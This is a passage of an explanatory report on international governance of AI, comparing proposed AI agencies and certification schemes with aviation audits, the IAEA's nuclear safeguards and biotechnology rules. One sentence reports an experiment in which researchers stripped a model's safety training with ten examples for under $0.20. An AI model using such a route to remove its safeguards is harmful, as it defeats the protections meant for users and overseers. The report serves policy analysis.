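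The July 2026 version is milder. In *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, Chesterman and Hall (2026), who had both been involved in the UN's advisory body on AI, wrote that the agency would maintain a shared evidence base, support common standards for testing and incident reporting, help governments learn to regulate, and give them a trusted place to exchange information about frontier risks. It would not license every model. They thought a coalition including Britain, France, Germany, India, Japan and the Gulf states could begin the work without waiting for a universal treaty. They argued that the United States and China would be indispensable in the long run but should not be able to delay the start.

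Their article does not mention inspections or penalties. The omission makes the agency easier to found, but it fits poorly with their argument that voluntary commitments by companies cannot replace public authority. A coalition without a treaty would have no authority over an American developer, though its members could refuse to buy that developer's products.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

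In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would check whether countries regulate AI properly. Other countries would restrict trade with those that do not. They call this jurisdictional certification, a jurisdiction being a territory with its own laws. The system would leave out military AI, because they expected arms control to take much longer.

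The first step is to agree on minimum standards. Under one version, every country would require licences for frontier models, the firms that train them and large data centres. Trager and colleagues suggested, as an example, licensing any model whose training takes more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and any data centre with more than 1,000 advanced chips. A developer would tell its national regulator in advance about the data, training method and hardware. Data centres could not sell computing power to unlicensed firms.

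They acknowledged that the threshold for models would have to fall as algorithms improve. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of a given level of performance drops about tenfold every two years. If the number of operations dropped that fast, a model that took 5 × 10²⁴ operations to train in 2023 could be matched in 2025 with 5 × 10²³. The newer model would be just as capable but would need no licence.

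The second step is an audit of each country. Auditors would check whether it had written the standards into law and whether its regulator could enforce them. They would not examine the models themselves. In the invented dispute over the blackout, they would check whether Norland's law makes developers hand over their records after an accident, and whether anyone enforces it. Trager and colleagues would keep international staff out of the leading laboratories because inspectors might learn technical secrets and pass them on. Countries too small or poor to run their own regulator could ask the organisation to monitor their firms.

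A country audited by the organisation could pass the right law, hire enough staff and still quietly overlook violations by its most important company. Auditors who saw only the regulator's files might miss this. The organisation could also track who owns advanced chips, which would give the auditors some evidence from outside the country's government.

The third step is trade restrictions. Certified countries would ban imports of products that contain AI from an uncertified country, and could stop exporting advanced chips to it. This gives Sudova something to withhold, which Manning's plan did not. If Norland lost its certificate, Sudova and the other certified countries would stop buying its grid software.

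How well certification works depends on how much a country sells abroad. In the earlier example of a six-month safety test, a country gained $10 billion by dropping the test while its rival kept it. If losing its certificate would cost it $15 billion in exports, it is better off keeping the test. If most of its customers are at home and it would lose only $3 billion, it still gains by dropping the test. Certification would therefore have the least influence on countries with very large home markets, such as the United States and China.

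Importing countries also lose from a ban, because they give up products they want, and each would rather leave the enforcement to others. Trager and colleagues suggested making enforcement of the trade restrictions a condition of certification. If Sudova's neighbour kept buying from Norland, the neighbour would lose its own certificate. Governments would then have to organise to avoid enforcement, rather than to bring it about as they usually do. Trager and colleagues admitted that this stricter version would be harder to launch, and that the departure of a few large markets could lead others to leave.

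A 2022 study by Hoffman and colleagues, cited as evidence that trade penalties work, found that treaties mostly failed to produce their intended effects but that those with trade provisions did much better. However, governments may accept trade penalties mainly in treaties they already intend to keep, which could explain the difference.

### The aviation audits behind the design

Civil aviation already has such a system. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member countries, sets minimum safety standards and audits how each country oversees its airlines, airports, aircraft and air navigation services. The auditors examine the country's aviation laws and its practice, including how it issues licences and resolves safety problems. ICAO publishes each country's level of compliance. If the auditors find that a country may be unable to oversee its aviation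 properly, they can record a "significant safety concern".

National authorities, not ICAO, ground aircraft, and Trager and colleagues describe how those authorities use ICAO's standards. The US Federal Aviation Administration assesses for itself whether a country meets the standards, and can bar that country's airlines from the United States if the country does not. China accepts foreign crew licences only if they meet ICAO's minimum standards, and the EU has a similar rule.

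A country that fails an audit can get help to fix the problem. After a 2016 audit left the Kyrgyz Republic with a significant safety concern, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States joined ICAO staff to train people on site, and donors provided courses in France, Britain and Singapore. ICAO later announced that the country had resolved the concern.

The Kyrgyz case is better evidence for assistance than for penalties. The EU banned all Kyrgyz airlines in 2006, but the country's oversight was still deficient at the audit ten years later. The ban was still in force in 2024, well after ICAO was satisfied, because each market decides for itself which airlines to admit. An AI certifier would have the same difficulty using exclusion to improve oversight in countries that want to comply but have no engineers to staff a regulator.

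Governments can also act without waiting for an audit. In 2015 Britain stopped all flights to and from the Egyptian resort of Sharm el Sheikh after an airliner from the resort crashed in the Sinai desert. Sudova could ban Norland's software the day after the blackout, with or without an international organisation. The organisation's findings would help other countries decide whether to follow.

AI would be harder to keep out than aircraft, because officials can turn a plane away at an airport, while people can download a model or use it over the internet. Trager and colleagues accepted that trade controls would have to develop further to deal with software. They noted that the major powers have similar interests in aviation safety but more divergent ones in AI, so they left open whether the organisation should belong to the UN or be an independent non-profit, and suggested reserving board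 seats for the countries with the most advanced AI industries.

### The companies' proposals of 2026

In June 2026 the heads of several AI companies joined the G7 leaders at a summit in Évian, France. There, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for a US-led standards body that would work closely with "the international democratic community", according to Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026). On 2 July, in the Financial Times, Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed a US-led forum of governments, independent technical experts and others. Chesterman and Hall thought this was better than leaving every country to improvise, but objected that the proposal did not mention the UN.

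By September Altman was arguing for global standards at the UN Security Council, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published two days before that report, also calls for linked national and international standards, common measurements and shared procedures for reporting incidents, but under American leadership. The standards would also cover AI systems that improve themselves, according to The News International's *OpenAI calls for US to take lead in global efforts* (2026). On 30 November OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes a starting point for shared safety standards and argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

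The Brookings commentary welcomes the offer of standards but says governments should change it. Companies dislike divergent national rules because these split their market, and purely technical standards would solve that problem while doing little for anyone else. The commentary therefore calls for standards on how companies behave, such as whether they give other developers access to computing power. It also calls for civil society to take part, for governments to oversee the process and for the standards to be enforceable, because a standard that companies may ignore is "only a suggestion". The criticism runs against the interests of Google and Meta, which are donors to Brookings.

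Its example of enforcement is banking, where national regulators apply the Basel capital rules. Banks already had regulators when those rules appeared, but many countries have no equivalent for AI, and ministers at a G20 meeting in 2026 agreed to avoid creating new regulators. Unless existing agencies took on the job, enforcement would need another penalty, and the obvious candidate is loss of market access.

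The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) describes plans for the companies to regulate themselves through a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees brokers and investment firms in the United States. The Authority is private, but federal law requires most brokers to join, and it can fine or expel them. An AI company could leave a similar body unless the law required membership.

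Earlier experience with voluntary clubs is discouraging. Large technology companies, academics and civil society groups founded the Partnership on AI in 2016 to develop guidance on AI. The digital rights group Access Now resigned in 2020 after concluding that the partnership had failed to influence its member companies (Roberts, Hine and colleagues, *Global AI governance*, 2024).

### One central body or many

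Roberts and colleagues argued against building new central institutions for AI. Governments see AI as a source of economic and military advantage, and no higher authority can enforce an agreement between them. International institutions would also struggle to help because they have more members than they once had, face more complex problems and often duplicate one another's mandates.

Roberts and colleagues thought that a single powerful agency, an "IAEA for AI", would be a poor fit. Nuclear inspectors can focus on scarce physical materials, whereas AI is a loose collection of problems in many sectors, and people disagree about what counts as harm. The agency would need unprecedented powers, including access to the work of private companies, and those companies would have strong commercial reasons to capture it. Roberts and colleagues found a handful of specialised new bodies more realistic,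 but feared that these would divide authority even further.

They preferred to strengthen the existing regime complex by improving coordination, sharing information and creating ways to resolve conflicts. When talks stall in one forum, work can continue in another. They pointed to climate policy, where governments spent decades seeking a central agreement, failed at Copenhagen in 2009 and then focused more on action by individual countries, local governments and companies.

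Roberts and colleagues conceded that AI involves more rivalry between states and more disputes over values than climate policy does. Members of a loose system can also shirk or break their promises, and companies can choose whichever forum suits them. Four organisations were already writing technical standards for AI.

Supporters of a central body have answers to much of this, though some wrote before Roberts and colleagues. Erdélyi and Goldsmith argued that without a lead agency, organisations compete and repeat one another's work. They saw enthusiasm fading in some groups because so little of the members' effort led to concrete action. Their lead agency would divide the work among existing bodies without replacing them. Roberts and colleagues want similar coordination, but the two sides disagree over whether one organisation has to be in charge of it.

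Chesterman and Hall argued that a common agency would give weaker states a voice and some expertise. They reasoned that most countries cannot meaningfully regulate frontier AI, so under a patchwork of national rules many will import rules and tools that others designed. Attending many overlapping forums is also expensive, and Roberts and colleagues accepted that poorly funded civil society groups would miss some of them.

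Certification avoids the objection about unprecedented powers, because national governments, rather than the central organisation, would enter laboratories and punish violators. It also uses the kind of physical bottleneck that Roberts and colleagues thought AI lacked, since only a few countries produce the specialised chips. Control over chips can limit the training of new models, but it would do little to stop the spread of a copied model because, as Trager and colleagues noted, running a finished model takes much less computing power than training one.

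The need for a single body also varies with the task. Two international research programmes can both be useful even if they overlap, but if two certifiers had different standards, Norland could apply to the more lenient one. Certification would therefore need either one certifier or an agreement among the large markets about whose certificates to accept, and that agreement would be about as hard to reach as a common standard.

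Roberts and colleagues suggested that the OECD supply expert guidance on AI for the time being, including indicators of good governance and a ranking of economic impact. Some states might ignore this work because they see the OECD as mainly European, so the G20 could commission specific projects from it, as it did on international tax. They doubted that the G20 would agree, given the rivalry among its members and China's preference for the UN. But they were somewhat encouraged by the G20's AI principles, which had drawn on the OECD's work, and by China's growing engagement with the OECD. Under this plan, a government that regulated AI badly would risk a poor score and pressure from other governments, but no formal penalty.

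## Nuclear energy: the Baruch Plan and the IAEA

Many designs for an AI agency copy the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks nuclear material in most of the world's countries. Governments founded it in 1957, a decade after a far more ambitious plan for nuclear energy failed at the United Nations.

### The American and Soviet plans of 1946

In January 1946, five months after the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the UN General Assembly created an Atomic Energy Commission of 12 countries. The commission was to propose ways to ensure that states used atomic energy only for peaceful purposes.

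The American government worked out its position in a report published in March. Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, chaired the committee that produced it, and David Lilienthal, who ran a public power agency, led a panel of advisers that included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. The panel's main difficulty was that power and bomb programmes use the same mines, plants and knowledge until their late stages. If states ran the plants themselves and only promised not to make bombs, inspectors would have to guess the intentions behind lawful work.

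The Acheson-Lilienthal report proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium and carry out every dangerous activity itself, such as enriching uranium or making plutonium. States could do the rest, including most research. This would simplify inspection, because a state caught building its own enrichment plant would have broken the rules whatever it said the plant was for. The authority would also spread its plants among many countries. If a government seized the plants on its territory, the other countries would be alerted, and they would have plants on their own territory and time to respond.

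Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had chosen as the American delegate, presented the plan to the commission on 14 June. According to a history by the Y-12 National Security Complex, an American nuclear weapons plant, he kept the authority but added penalties for violators and insisted that no state could veto them in the Security Council. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working.

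Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first sign a convention that banned the production and use of atomic weapons. Within three months of ratifying it, they would destroy their existing weapons, which only the United States had. Controls would follow, and the veto would stay.

Each side asked the other to take the first risk. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and handed over its uranium while the United States still had bombs. Under Gromyko's, the United States would have scrapped its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own.

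Baruch resisted changes for months, and Time's *Atomic Age*, a report from those weeks, criticises him for it. The Soviet position moved a little. Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's papers, describes a letter of October 1946 in which a scientific adviser warned that the Soviet Union appeared to oppose any verification. In November the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, suggested that the Soviet Union call for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system, and Stalin agreed. The Soviet Union could presumably still have used its veto to protect itself under that arrangement.

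On 30 December the commission adopted a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto it. The Council asked for a second report in March 1947 and talks continued into 1948, but by then the plan had no chance. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

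### Competing explanations for the failure

One explanation for the plan's failure is its penalties. The Soviet Union abstained because it would not give up its veto, according to the US Department of Energy's *International control*, although its stated reason was that the plan did not prohibit the bomb. A newspaper report in Columbia Journalism School's *1946* shows that Gromyko was still objecting to the loss of the veto on the day of the vote. If this was the real obstacle, Baruch ruined a plan that might have worked. The clause he fought for was worth little, because punishing a great power for building atomic bombs would probably have meant war, whatever the Council's voting rules.

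Another explanation for the plan's failure is that it would have made the American lead permanent. Molotov said so publicly in October 1946. Even after the United States had destroyed its bombs, American scientists would have known how to make more, while Soviet scientists would have been forbidden to learn. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, reports that Boudreaux and colleagues accept this explanation. They conclude that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's technological advantage. China could make the same objection to the American-led standards bodies that the heads of AI companies proposed in 2026.

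A third possibility is that neither government was willing to go without the bomb. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build one. The United States kept producing bombs during the talks. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the US saw them as a counterweight to Soviet troops in Europe while its own army was shrinking. Forty years later Gromyko wrote that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not either.

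The third explanation is the best supported, because it accounts for the conduct of both sides and some of the evidence comes from Stalin's own files. The case is not conclusive, since Gromyko was recalling a refusal he had himself defended, and nobody tested the Soviet position by offering a plan that kept the veto. If the explanation is right, Baruch's penalties affected how the talks failed, but the talks would have failed without them.

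The episode also counts against a simple reading of Manning's claim that governments agree after a catastrophe. Hiroshima led them to negotiate within months. Hatz reports that Zaidi and Dafoe found that governments seriously considered proposals between 1944 and 1951 that would normally have seemed naive. None of those proposals produced an agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, the two countries whose agreement mattered most, and the votes of the commission's other ten members could not substitute for one.

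### The exchange of technology for inspection

By the end of 1953 Britain and the Soviet Union had tested bombs, so it was too late for an international monopoly. In his "Atoms for Peace" speech, President Eisenhower proposed an exchange instead. An international agency would help countries obtain reactors, fuel and training, and they would accept inspections to show that they were not using this help to make weapons. The IAEA started work on those terms in 1957 with both American and Soviet support. Unlike the Baruch Plan of 1946, the agency did not require states with bombs to give them up.

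In its early years the agency could inspect only what a country had agreed to place under its supervision, often a single imported reactor. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, greatly extended what it could inspect. The five states that had tested a bomb before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could keep their weapons but promised to negotiate on disarmament. All other members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and to put all their nuclear material under IAEA supervision. In return, they kept the right to peaceful nuclear technology. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined.

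Boudreaux and colleagues argue, in Hatz's summary, that the treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other's weapons and both wanted to stop the spread. The order of events fits this, since the two failed to agree on limits for themselves in 1946 but agreed in 1968 to limit other countries. An AI treaty on this pattern would suit the leading powers, but other countries would have reason to call it unfair, as many have called the nuclear treaty.

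The IAEA's Board of Governors has 35 member countries. According to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), 13 seats go to countries with advanced nuclear technology, and the agency's full membership elects the other 22 for two-year terms, taking regional balance into account. The Board can decide by vote and no member has a veto, whereas in the G20 one government's objection can normally stop a decision.

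### How safeguards work

Safeguards are the IAEA's checks on whether a state has diverted nuclear material to weapons. They begin with the state declaring all its nuclear material and the design of each plant. The state then reports what enters and leaves.

Inspectors check these reports with a method much like a shop's stocktaking. They work out how much material a plant should contain, measure how much it does contain, and compare the two:

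**material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock**

Suppose a hypothetical plant starts the year with 120 kg of plutonium, receives 60 kg and ships 55 kg. It should end the year with 125 kg, but its measured stock is 123.5 kg. The material unaccounted for is 120 + 60 − 55 − 123.5 = 1.5 kg. The IAEA compares this figure with a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a state could make one bomb, which it sets at 8 kg for plutonium. A gap of 1.5 kg is well below that and could come from measurement errors or from material stuck in the pipes. If the measured stock were only 115 kg, the gap would be 10 kg, more than enough for a bomb, and the agency would demand an explanation.

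The method is much weaker at large plants. If a plant processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. The loss of enough plutonium for one bomb would not show up in the annual figures. Taking stock every month helps, because about 667 kg passes through in a month and 1% of that is less than 7 kg. But someone who removed 1 kg a month would have 12 kg by the end of the year, and no single month would look suspicious.

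IAEA inspectors also use seals and cameras. If a container's seal is intact at the next visit, they can rely on the previous measurement without opening the container. Cameras show whether anyone has moved material between visits. The agency calls this unbroken record "continuity of knowledge". If the record breaks because a camera stops or inspectors cannot get in, they may have to find and measure everything again.

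On site, inspectors count and weigh items, take samples, and wipe surfaces to pick up tiny particles that reveal past work. They visit more often where the material is closer to being usable in a bomb. IAEA guidelines call for monthly checks of highly enriched uranium.

If inspectors find a problem, they report it to the director general, who informs the Board. The Board decides whether the state has failed to comply and reports non-compliance to the UN Security Council. The IAEA can withdraw its technical help, but only the Council can order sanctions that bind every UN member. Baruch had wanted to exclude the veto from decisions on sanctions, but the IAEA's founders left it in.

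In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 inspections at over 1,300 facilities. Its regular budget for 2026 is €442.1 million, and it expects €759 million from all sources, according to *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027*. This money also pays for work on nuclear safety, medicine and development. The regular budget has no nominal growth, so inflation reduces what it can buy.

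A treaty obliges IAEA members to contribute, but many pay late. The EU complained that €124.2 million was outstanding, nearly a third of what members owed to the regular budget for 2025.

### Iraq and the limits of declared sites

Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors regularly checked the nuclear material it had declared. After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they discovered a large secret uranium enrichment programme, part of it at a site they had been visiting for years. The regular checks had not revealed the programme because they covered only declared material.

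In response, the IAEA's Board approved a model Additional Protocol in 1997. A state that accepts it must supply more information, including on uranium mines and the manufacture of enrichment equipment, and admit inspectors at short notice to places outside its declared nuclear sites. Of the 182 states with comprehensive safeguards agreements in 2024, 137 also had an Additional Protocol in force, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. The IAEA concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of these. For another 61, it could conclude only that declared nuclear material was in peaceful use.

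States can refuse the Protocol, so those with something to hide may never accept it. New agreements can also repeat the old weakness of limiting inspections to declared sites. The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps* reports that a proposed nuclear deal between the United States and Saudi Arabia would have this limit, though it would allow inspections with as little as two hours' notice.

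### North Korea and the failure of enforcement

In North Korea, the inspectors found the problem early. The government declared in 1992 that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once. Chemical analysis of samples showed that it had done so several times and probably had more plutonium than it admitted. The IAEA asked to see two suspected waste stores, but North Korea refused. In 1993 the Board reported the country to the Security Council, which only called on it to cooperate.

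A 1994 deal with the United States froze North Korea's plutonium programme. After the deal collapsed, North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002, announced in 2003 that it was leaving the treaty, and tested a bomb in 2006. Members may withdraw with three months' notice, so a state can use its membership to acquire technology and then leave. The IAEA still keeps staff ready to return "if and when requested", according to its *Safeguards in 2025*. Meanwhile, North Korea is expanding its uranium enrichment.

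### Iran, from discovery to the loss of access

An Iranian opposition group, not the IAEA, exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002. Inspectors then confirmed that Iran had broken its obligations, and the Board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006. That time Russia and China did not use their vetoes, and the Council imposed sanctions. In 2015 Iran agreed with six powers to limit its programme and accept much closer inspection in exchange for sanctions relief.

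According to Wasil and colleagues, the United States left the deal in 2018 and reimposed its sanctions. The IAEA's reports showed that Iran continued to comply at first, but it gradually stopped as the sanctions tightened. It stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021. Inspection and benefits together had, then, restrained Iran for a time, and the restraint weakened after the benefits disappeared.

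A separate dispute concerned uranium particles that inspectors had found at three undeclared places. After years of unsatisfactory answers from Iran, the Board ruled on 12 June 2025 that the country was not complying. Nineteen members voted in favour, three voted against and 11 abstained, according to DW. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States soon joined. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and on 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation. A second war began on 28 February 2026.

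The Board had put off reporting its finding to the Security Council to give Iran more time, as the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026) explains. It voted to report it on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to three with eight abstentions. Russia, China and Niger voted against, according to Murphy's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). If the Board had followed the G20's consensus rule, Russia or China alone could have blocked both resolutions. But the two countries also have vetoes in the Security Council, so the second vote was largely symbolic. An analyst called it "an exercise in futility" in Gauquelin and Zappei's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

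The 2015 deal had an unusual way round this obstacle. If one of its members complained of a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A veto could therefore help restore the sanctions but not block them. Britain, France and Germany used this "snapback" procedure in 2025, although Russia and China disputed its legality. The restored sanctions did not persuade Iran to readmit the inspectors. The founders of an AI commission could copy the rule, but the permanent members would have to accept it in advance.

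By November 2026, the only nuclear facility in Iran that the IAEA had inspected since the first war was Bushehr, an undamaged power station. The agency has lost track of 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%. At 60% enrichment, that stock would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235. The IAEA's "significant quantity" for highly enriched uranium, roughly the amount needed for one bomb, is 25 kg of uranium-235, so the stock would be enough for ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Nobody outside Iran knows how much of it survived the bombing. The IAEA also does not know the exact location of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which inspectors had been due to visit on the day the bombing began.

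*Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Associated Press, 2026) gives Iran's reasons for refusing. Iran said that talks on inspections could not resume while the American president was threatening further attacks. It also worried that information about its programme might leak, and complained that the United States had offered up to $20 million for such information. The United States, Britain, France and Germany replied that there was no technical obstacle to inspections and accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Iran's leaders may be using the threats as an excuse, but an inspector's record of where a country keeps its uranium would also help anyone who wanted to bomb it. A register of AI data centres would carry the same risk.

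Iran may leave the treaty, as North Korea did. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reports that members of parliament were debating withdrawal in mid-November. Ten days later, a senior member told the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti (2026) that several bills were ready and were awaiting a decision by the country's leaders.

### How much the IAEA has changed

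In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today. IAEA safeguards probably helped keep the number down, because a government that can see that its neighbours are not building a bomb has less reason to build one. American promises to defend allies, the cost of a bomb and the Non-Proliferation Treaty itself also helped, and these causes are hard to separate. Most of the states that the IAEA inspects have probably never wanted a bomb, so their compliance is weak evidence of the effect of inspection.

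The difficult cases are more informative. In Iraq, the inspectors lacked the right to inspect undeclared sites. In North Korea, they detected the false declaration, but no penalty was strong enough to change the government's course. In Iran, they measured the stock of enriched uranium to a tenth of a kilogram until the bombing began. An AI agency would need legal access to undeclared sites as well as declared ones, and governments prepared to act on its findings.

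### What AI shares with nuclear energy

Hatz found that writers who compare AI with nuclear technology usually note that both came from scientific breakthroughs, have civilian and military uses, matter greatly to the balance of power, and could do harm on a global scale. These similarities explain why governments might want an agency for AI, but they do not show that its inspectors could do their job. Inspectors would need something to measure, and the leading candidate is computing power. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, argue that it is measurable and that developers cannot train frontier models without it.

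The IAEA's formula works well for chips. If a data centre starts the year with 10,000 advanced chips, receives 2,000, ships 500 and has 11,450 at the end, then 50 are missing. Chips come in whole numbers, so counting them avoids the measurement error found at a plutonium plant. The industry is also concentrated. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing performance and China about 15%.

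Undeclared chips would be harder to find because they are not radioactive, as Sastry and colleagues note in a work reviewed by Hatz, and smugglers already trade in them. Gomes describes a network, broken up by American prosecutors in 2025, that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is more than 5,000 chips, five times the number at which Trager and colleagues suggested requiring a licence for a data centre.

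Even a complete count would not show how the chips were used. An inspector who finds 8 kg of plutonium knows that it could make a bomb, but the same 11,450 chips could run a search engine or train a dangerous model, so inspectors would also need records of how developers used them. The IAEA has used its 8 kg figure for decades because the physics of plutonium does not change, whereas a threshold for computing power would have to keep falling as better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given capability. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that regulators lower their limit whenever a model reaches an existing level of performance with less computation.

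The largest difference between nuclear material and AI models is that models can be copied. Stealing 10 kg of plutonium leaves a gap in the accounts, but copying a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, leaves the original in place. Opening and closing stock are both one model, so the material unaccounted for is zero even though a copy has been stolen. Many developers also publish their weights for anyone to download. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers removed a model's safety training with ten examples and less than $0.20 of computing, far too little for an inspector of data centres to notice.

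Baker, one of the more hopeful writers in Hatz's review, argues that AI verification could become about as manageable as nuclear verification if it concentrates on chips and if governments develop the methods in advance. The second condition is hard to meet because AI models improve within months, while the IAEA got the Additional Protocol only after a war and the discovery of Iraq's programme, 40 years after its founding.

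Critics also object that private companies lead AI, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology from the start, and that the world has no shared view of AI's dangers like the one that followed Hiroshima. The first is a practical problem that national laws could address, as they do for chemical plants. The second objection is weaker than it looks, because shared alarm did not get the Baruch Plan adopted, and the IAEA came 12 years after Hiroshima, when the leading powers had found a deal that suited them.

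That exchange would be difficult to repeat for AI. In the 1950s most countries could not get a reactor without foreign help, so they had reason to accept inspectors in return for one. Today a country can download a capable AI model for free, which leaves an agency with less to offer. Computing power would be a better reward, because few countries have enough to train their own advanced models. But most of it would have to come from the United States and China, whose AI developers the agency would most need to inspect. The IAEA faced less of this problem because the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require the five nuclear-weapon states, which include the agency's main early suppliers of technology, to accept inspection of their own programmes.

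## Biotechnology: self-regulation, the weapons ban and the Cartagena Protocol

IAEA inspectors can account for plutonium because it is scarce and does not reproduce. Thousands of ordinary laboratories handle bacteria and viruses, which do reproduce, so most efforts to control biotechnology have not used inspectors. These efforts include safety rules that scientists drafted for themselves, a weapons ban with no means of checking compliance, a treaty on trade in modified organisms, and an expert committee on gene editing.

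### Asilomar and the rules for recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biochemists learned to join DNA from different species and grow the result in bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. One of them, Paul Berg of Stanford University, worked with DNA from a monkey tumour virus. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes a 1971 summer school in Sicily where Berg presented this research and about eighty people discussed its hazards until midnight. Nobody could predict how the new organisms would behave. According to *Trust in Science*, researchers worried most about experiments with antibiotic resistance, bacterial toxins and viruses that can cause cancer.

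In April 1974 Berg brought seven scientists together at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In July they published an open letter in *Science*, asking colleagues to hold off until an international conference had assessed the danger. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls this the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science, and reports that everyone observed it despite many protests.

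The conference met in February 1975 at Asilomar, on the Californian coast, with about 150 scientists and some lawyers and journalists. According to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*, the participants adopted two principles: researchers should plan containment as part of an experiment's design, and its strength should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. *CRISPR as agent* describes the most significant outcome as a scale of four levels of physical containment, from minimal to high. An experiment with frog DNA needed only a low-risk laboratory, but one with mouse DNA needed a moderate-risk laboratory because the DNA of warm-blooded animals might contain viruses that infect people. Researchers also had to use weakened bacteria that would struggle to survive outside the laboratory, and to postpone a few kinds of experiment, such as copying DNA from the most dangerous germs.

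Funders then turned the grades into rules. An advisory committee of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) met immediately after the conference and recommended the Asilomar grades as interim guidelines. The NIH issued its own version in 1976, and a university that ignored it could lose its grants. In Western Europe, a committee of the European Molecular Biology Organization worked on guidelines from 1975 to 1980. No government had signed a treaty, but the laboratory guidelines became the international standard, according to the encyclopedia article *Asilomar Conference*.

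Asilomar produced a statement and a grading system that led scientists to stop some experiments for about seven months and then move others into safer laboratories. Later work suggested that the danger was much smaller than people had feared, and the NIH lowered the containment levels for many experiments. The rules therefore probably prevented little disease, although nobody could have known that in 1975. The rules also had drawbacks. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* quotes Francis Black of Yale, who warned at an earlier meeting that precautions would reduce the number of grants and slow research. Black argued that people trying to control cancer should accept some risk.

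Conditions in 1975 favoured self-regulation. Few laboratories could do the work, a handful of public agencies paid for most of it, and researchers who paused their experiments could expect to resume them soon. The NIH's guidelines did not bind private companies, which followed them voluntarily. The AI researchers who drew up principles in 2017 met at the same conference centre, but they had no equivalent of the NIH to make those principles a condition of funding.

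The organisers of the 1975 conference left biological weapons off the agenda. In April 1974, the same month as Berg's meeting at MIT, the Soviet government had founded an agency that would use the new techniques to make such weapons.

### A weapons ban without verification

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) opened for signature in 1972 and came into force a month after Asilomar. It was the first treaty to ban an entire category of weapons, and it now has 189 members. They promise never to develop, produce or stockpile germs or toxins of types or in quantities that have no peaceful justification. Legality therefore depends on purpose, so a member may grow anthrax bacteria to develop a vaccine but not to make a weapon.

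A member that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council. Neither route was promising against the Soviet Union, which had a veto in the Council.

Biopreparat, a Soviet agency that looked like a civilian organisation, employed 30,000 to 40,000 people and engineered bacteria to resist antibiotics. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed tainted meat. Outsiders learned the scale of the programme from defectors, as Wasil and colleagues note, and the treaty's procedures detected nothing. In 1992 President Yeltsin admitted to offensive work at Sverdlovsk, but *The BWC Protocol* (Ward, 2004) reports that Russian diplomats later repeated the story about meat during talks on strengthening the treaty.

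### The inspection protocol of 2001

Those talks began in 1995, after the revelations about the Soviet and Iraqi programmes and the conclusion of a chemical weapons treaty that provided for inspectors. Members wanted to add a legally binding protocol to the BWC. By 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had written a 218-page compromise. Under it, governments would declare their most relevant laboratories and factories, admit visitors to some of them, and accept an investigation if another member had grounds for suspicion. Supporters wanted any government considering a weapons programme to doubt that it could hide one, though they did not expect inspectors to find every secret laboratory.

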